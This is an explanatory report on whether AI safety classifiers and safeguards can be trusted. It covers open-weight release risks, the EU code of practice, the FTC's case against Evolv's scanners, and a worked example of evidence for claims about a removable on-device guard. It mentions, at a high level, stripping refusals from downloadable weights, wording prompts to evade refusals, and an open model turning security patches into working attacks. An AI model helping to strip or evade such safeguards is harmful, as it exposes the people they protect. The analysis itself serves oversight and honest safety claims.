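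Developers can also withhold the weights or delay their release. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. Selected users would first use the model through a server, then the public would get monitored access, and the weights would be released only if the evidence supported it. During the early stages, the company can watch for misuse, update its classifiers and close accounts. Tse and colleagues argue for a more cautious threshold for open-weight models because none of these measures work after release. One company's restraint doesn't bind its rivals, but it can still delay misuse if they need months to catch up.

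AISI describes that time as a chance for defenders to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before similarly capable models become available without safeguards. But a repair helps only once people have installed it. Epoch AI's Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Shipping updates faster would reduce this danger whatever model the attacker used.

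It is unclear how much damage capable open-weight models have done so far. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had caused alarm in April 2026 with its skill at finding software flaws. More than a month after the weights came out, he had seen little public evidence of a big change. A wave of serious security flaws in October made him more nervous, but he largely stands by his view that such models speed up existing attacks rather than create a wholly new level of danger. A month or two is a short time to judge this, and victims don't always report attacks or know that AI played a part.

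Lambert's main reason is that a working attack is only one step towards harm. With the Firefox flaw, the attacker still has to set up a website and get people to visit it. Each further step may depend on another company's service, and that company can check what the attacker does there. A web host can take down a malicious site, a phone network can block a number that sends thousands of messages, and a bank can delay a suspicious payment. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order and the customer's identity.

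The owner of the laptop can't switch these checks off, and they apply no matter which model the owner used or whether it had a guard. They can fail, because criminals use false identities and look for careless companies. They also can't prevent harm that requires no outside service, such as a fake nude picture that a teenager makes on a laptop and shows to classmates on its screen.

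## What rules ask of a safety claim: the EU code of practice and the US action against Evolv

A company can honestly sell a safety classifier that the owner can remove, as long as its claims account for removal. Two sets of rules help show what evidence such claims need: the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the US ban on deceptive advertising, which regulators applied in 2024 to Evolv Technologies, a maker of weapons scanners. Neither was written for classifiers on phones. The EU chapter covers the most advanced AI models, and the Evolv case concerned scanners at the entrances to schools and stadiums.

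### What the EU code requires of a safeguard

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyber attacks. The EU's code of practice gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

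The main rule on safeguards is Measure 5.1, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full online. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example when someone retrains the model or words a prompt to get round its refusals. Companies must judge this "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy", so a safeguard that is good enough on a company's own server can be inadequate in a file that anyone can download.

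A guard model could count as a safeguard under the code, since the code's examples include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and tools that a company offers to others. But companies have to leave a safety margin in case people circumvent, deactivate or subvert their safeguards. The more a company relies on a safeguard to judge a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it has to test that safeguard, including under attack.

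The company then reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The company has to describe the limitations of its safeguards and the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. If that case depends on a guard that the user can delete, the company has to include deletion among those conditions, and would then have to explain why the risk is still acceptable.

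### When anyone can download the weights

The code allows open-weight releases, although it gives holding the weights back at first as an example of a safeguard. Refusals and companion guards are weak grounds for such a release under the code, because its definition of a "model" includes versions with few or no safeguards, and the company's tests must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as people likely to misuse it could. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, which relied on neither refusals nor a classifier, is an example of such a test.

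If a risk turns out to be unacceptable after release, the code's remedies include withdrawing or recalling the model, but this doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. The safety margin for an open-weight model therefore has to cover weaknesses discovered after release as well as known ones.

These duties mostly don't apply to people who remove a model's refusals and republish it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes far less, so the original company has to account for such copies before it publishes the weights.

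### Who has to follow the code

The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Open-source models in this group lose their usual exemptions. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

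A phone guard falls far below the threshold. The Commission associates training a model of about a billion parameters, the size of Meta's small guard, with 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the threshold. A guard that can write only a verdict and some category codes probably isn't a general-purpose model. The chapter also applies to models rather than to the products built on them, so a developer who adds a guard to a chat app has no duties under it.

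The AI Office began enforcing the rules for the companies they cover on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A July amendment delayed other parts of the AI Act but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

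In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some covered safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the recipients. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk got extra questions.

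The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Apple and Meta are not on the list. A company that hasn't signed has the same legal duties if the law covers its model, but it must find another way to show that it meets them.

The code's weak point is the word "sufficiently", because the code sets no minimum recall and doesn't say how long a safeguard should withstand an attack. Companies largely set their own criteria and argue that they have met them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that companies don't have to disclose such choices, including when they stopped testing, as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy to make them visible. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose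 AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that this discretion makes it hard to compare companies' biological tests or tell whether safeguards still work after release.

### The scanner that missed a knife

Evolv sells scanners that people walk through at the entrances of schools, hospitals and stadiums. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of misrepresenting what the scanners could do. According to the complaint, Evolv advertised that they would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. It also claimed that they were faster and more accurate than metal detectors and would cut labour costs by 70%. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

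The FTC alleged that Evolv's scanners had missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. In response, school officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv introduced a new setting in 2023 to catch more knives, but told customers that the scanners would still miss some and give more false alarms, and that schools might need extra staff.

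Evolv agreed to settle, so no court has ruled on the allegations. The proposed order would ban the company from misrepresenting its scanners' detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, test results or use of AI. It would also let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order takes legal effect once a judge signs it, and the FTC's case page still listed the case as pending in September 2026.

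The case rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Inside Global Tech quotes the complaint's phrase "false or unsupported claims". An advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a company can break the rule with an unsupported claim even if nobody has disproved it. "Designed with families in mind" is too vague to test, but "detects all weapons" and, for a nudity filter, "zero loopholes" are objective claims that a single confirmed miss would disprove.

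Two accurate figures can mislead a buyer when a seller presents them together. A scanner may catch most knives at one setting and raise few false alarms at another, but a buyer who saw both figures without the settings would expect it to do both at once. A classifier's recall and false positive rate likewise depend on its threshold, so a developer should report both at the threshold users will have.

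### A new EU ban on undressing apps

A newer EU rule is more relevant to phone apps. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of an identifiable person without that person's consent. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban covers systems built to create this material and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it.

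The maker of an ordinary picture generator therefore needs some safeguard, and might choose a classifier that runs on the phone. It is unclear whether a classifier counts as a reasonable measure if the user can switch it off. The maker's case looks weak, because the user is the person the safeguard has to stop. The classifier would be easier to justify if switching it off also disabled the generator.

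Regulators can also act on the harm itself, whatever the company has claimed. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over its AI tool, Grok, under a different law after sexualised fakes and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### A form for a supportable claim

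The EU code and the Evolv case suggest most of what a maker should write down before advertising a removable classifier. The code covers the adversary, the possibility that somebody deactivates the safeguard, and tests of the safeguard under attack. The Evolv case adds error rates that the maker can back up. Neither covers the share of devices on which the classifier is running, which is essential for any safeguard that people can switch off.

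Suppose a small company makes a chat app in which adults practise English with an AI tutor. A small safety classifier on the user's phone checks each of the tutor's replies. This example and all its figures are invented.

| Item | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Protected party | Adult learners who get a harmful reply they didn't ask for |
| Adversary | None, because the guard is there to catch the tutor's mistakes |
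| Who can switch it off | The user, in the app's settings, and the company, in an update |
| Share of devices on which it is active | 96% of the phones that report the setting, which 60% of users have agreed to do |
| Recall | 87% of 1,000 harmful replies in the company's published English test set |
| False positive rate | 3% of 2,000 harmless replies from real lessons, at the same threshold |
| Results against adaptive attackers | Five hired testers had a day each, and all five got a harmful reply past the guard |
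| What happens on failure | A missed reply appears on the screen with a button to report it. If the guard doesn't load, the app shows no replies. |

The company had to run its own tests. Meta's figures for its safety classifier for phones would not have been enough, because they come from Meta's tests and vary widely between languages.

A test set also has to be large enough for the figure it produces. The margin of error for a measured rate p on n items is roughly:

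margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a catch rate of 87% on 1,000 items, the formula gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. On 100 items the margin would be nearly 7 points, and the company could not distinguish its guard from one that caught 82%. The formula accounts only for chance, so it can't correct for test replies that are easier to catch than the ones learners get.

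The 96% in the table covers only the 60% of users who report their setting, so the company knows that the guard is on for 0.6 × 0.96, or about 58%, of all users. The true share could be anywhere from 58%, if none of the remaining users have it on, to about 98%, if they all do. It is probably near the top of that range, but people who refuse to share data may also be more likely to turn the guard off.

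Even an exact figure for the share of phones with the guard on wouldn't give the share of harmful replies that the guard checks. Some learners may have turned it off because it kept interrupting conversations about crime or medicine, where harmful replies are more common. If the 4% of phones with the guard off get 30% of the harmful replies, the guard checks 700 of every 1,000 harmful replies and, at a catch rate of 87%, catches 609. Multiplying 96% by 87% would give an estimate of about 835.

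This evidence would support the following claim:

> The guard checks the tutor's replies and is on by default. It caught 87% of the harmful replies in our English test. You can turn it off in the settings, and it won't reliably stop someone trying to get harmful answers.

It would not support this one:

> Our on-device AI guard keeps learners safe and prevents misuse of the tutor.

The guard missed 13% of harmful replies, which contradicts the claim "keeps learners safe". The company's own testers disproved the claim "prevents misuse" within a day, and most people who want to misuse the product would need only to switch the guard off in the settings.

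### "Private", "on by default", "hard to remove" and "prevents misuse"

An advertisement can easily run these four claims together, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

"Private" is a claim about where data goes. A company can support it by recording everything the app sends over the network and letting outsiders inspect the code. The claim has to be specific. The language app sends some users' guard settings to the company, so "nothing leaves your phone" would be false even if every message stayed on it. If the tutor runs in the cloud, the company can say only that the guard sends no messages anywhere. Evidence of privacy doesn't show that the guard works, since a guard that approved every reply would be just as private.

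To check a claim that a guard is "on by default", someone has to install the app on a new phone, look at the setting, and repeat this for each type of account. For Google's nude-image warnings, the claim would be true for teenagers but not adults. Existing users need a separate check, because an update may leave their old setting in place. This evidence is easy to collect, but it shows only the setting people start with. The company has to count users to find out how many still have the guard on a year later.

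A claim that a classifier is "hard to remove" means little unless the company says who would find it hard. A child may be unable to remove a filter that a parent can turn off in a few seconds. To test the claim, the company could give phones running the classifier to people like those it is meant to resist, let them use any help they can find online, and count how many stop it from running within a stated time.

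Such a trial has to be fairly large. If none of 20 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate all 20 would fail about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result can also go out of date as soon as one person publishes a method that works. The language app's developer can't make this claim, because users can turn off its guard in the settings.

The claim "prevents misuse" needs the most evidence because it is about harm in the world. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse an app and its guard stops 400 of them. If 300 of those 400 then succeed with another app, the guard has blocked 40% of the attempts but prevented only 10% of the misuse. The company's records would show the 400 blocked attempts, but not what happened on the other app.

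To measure prevention properly, the company could give the guard to a random half of its new users and compare how much harm each half later caused, but it can't see what people do in other apps, and few would report it truthfully. Most companies should therefore claim only what they can count, such as the share of harmful requests that the guard blocked in a named test. A promise to make misuse "impossible", like the British government's pledge about nude pictures on children's phones, would also need evidence about every other device within reach.
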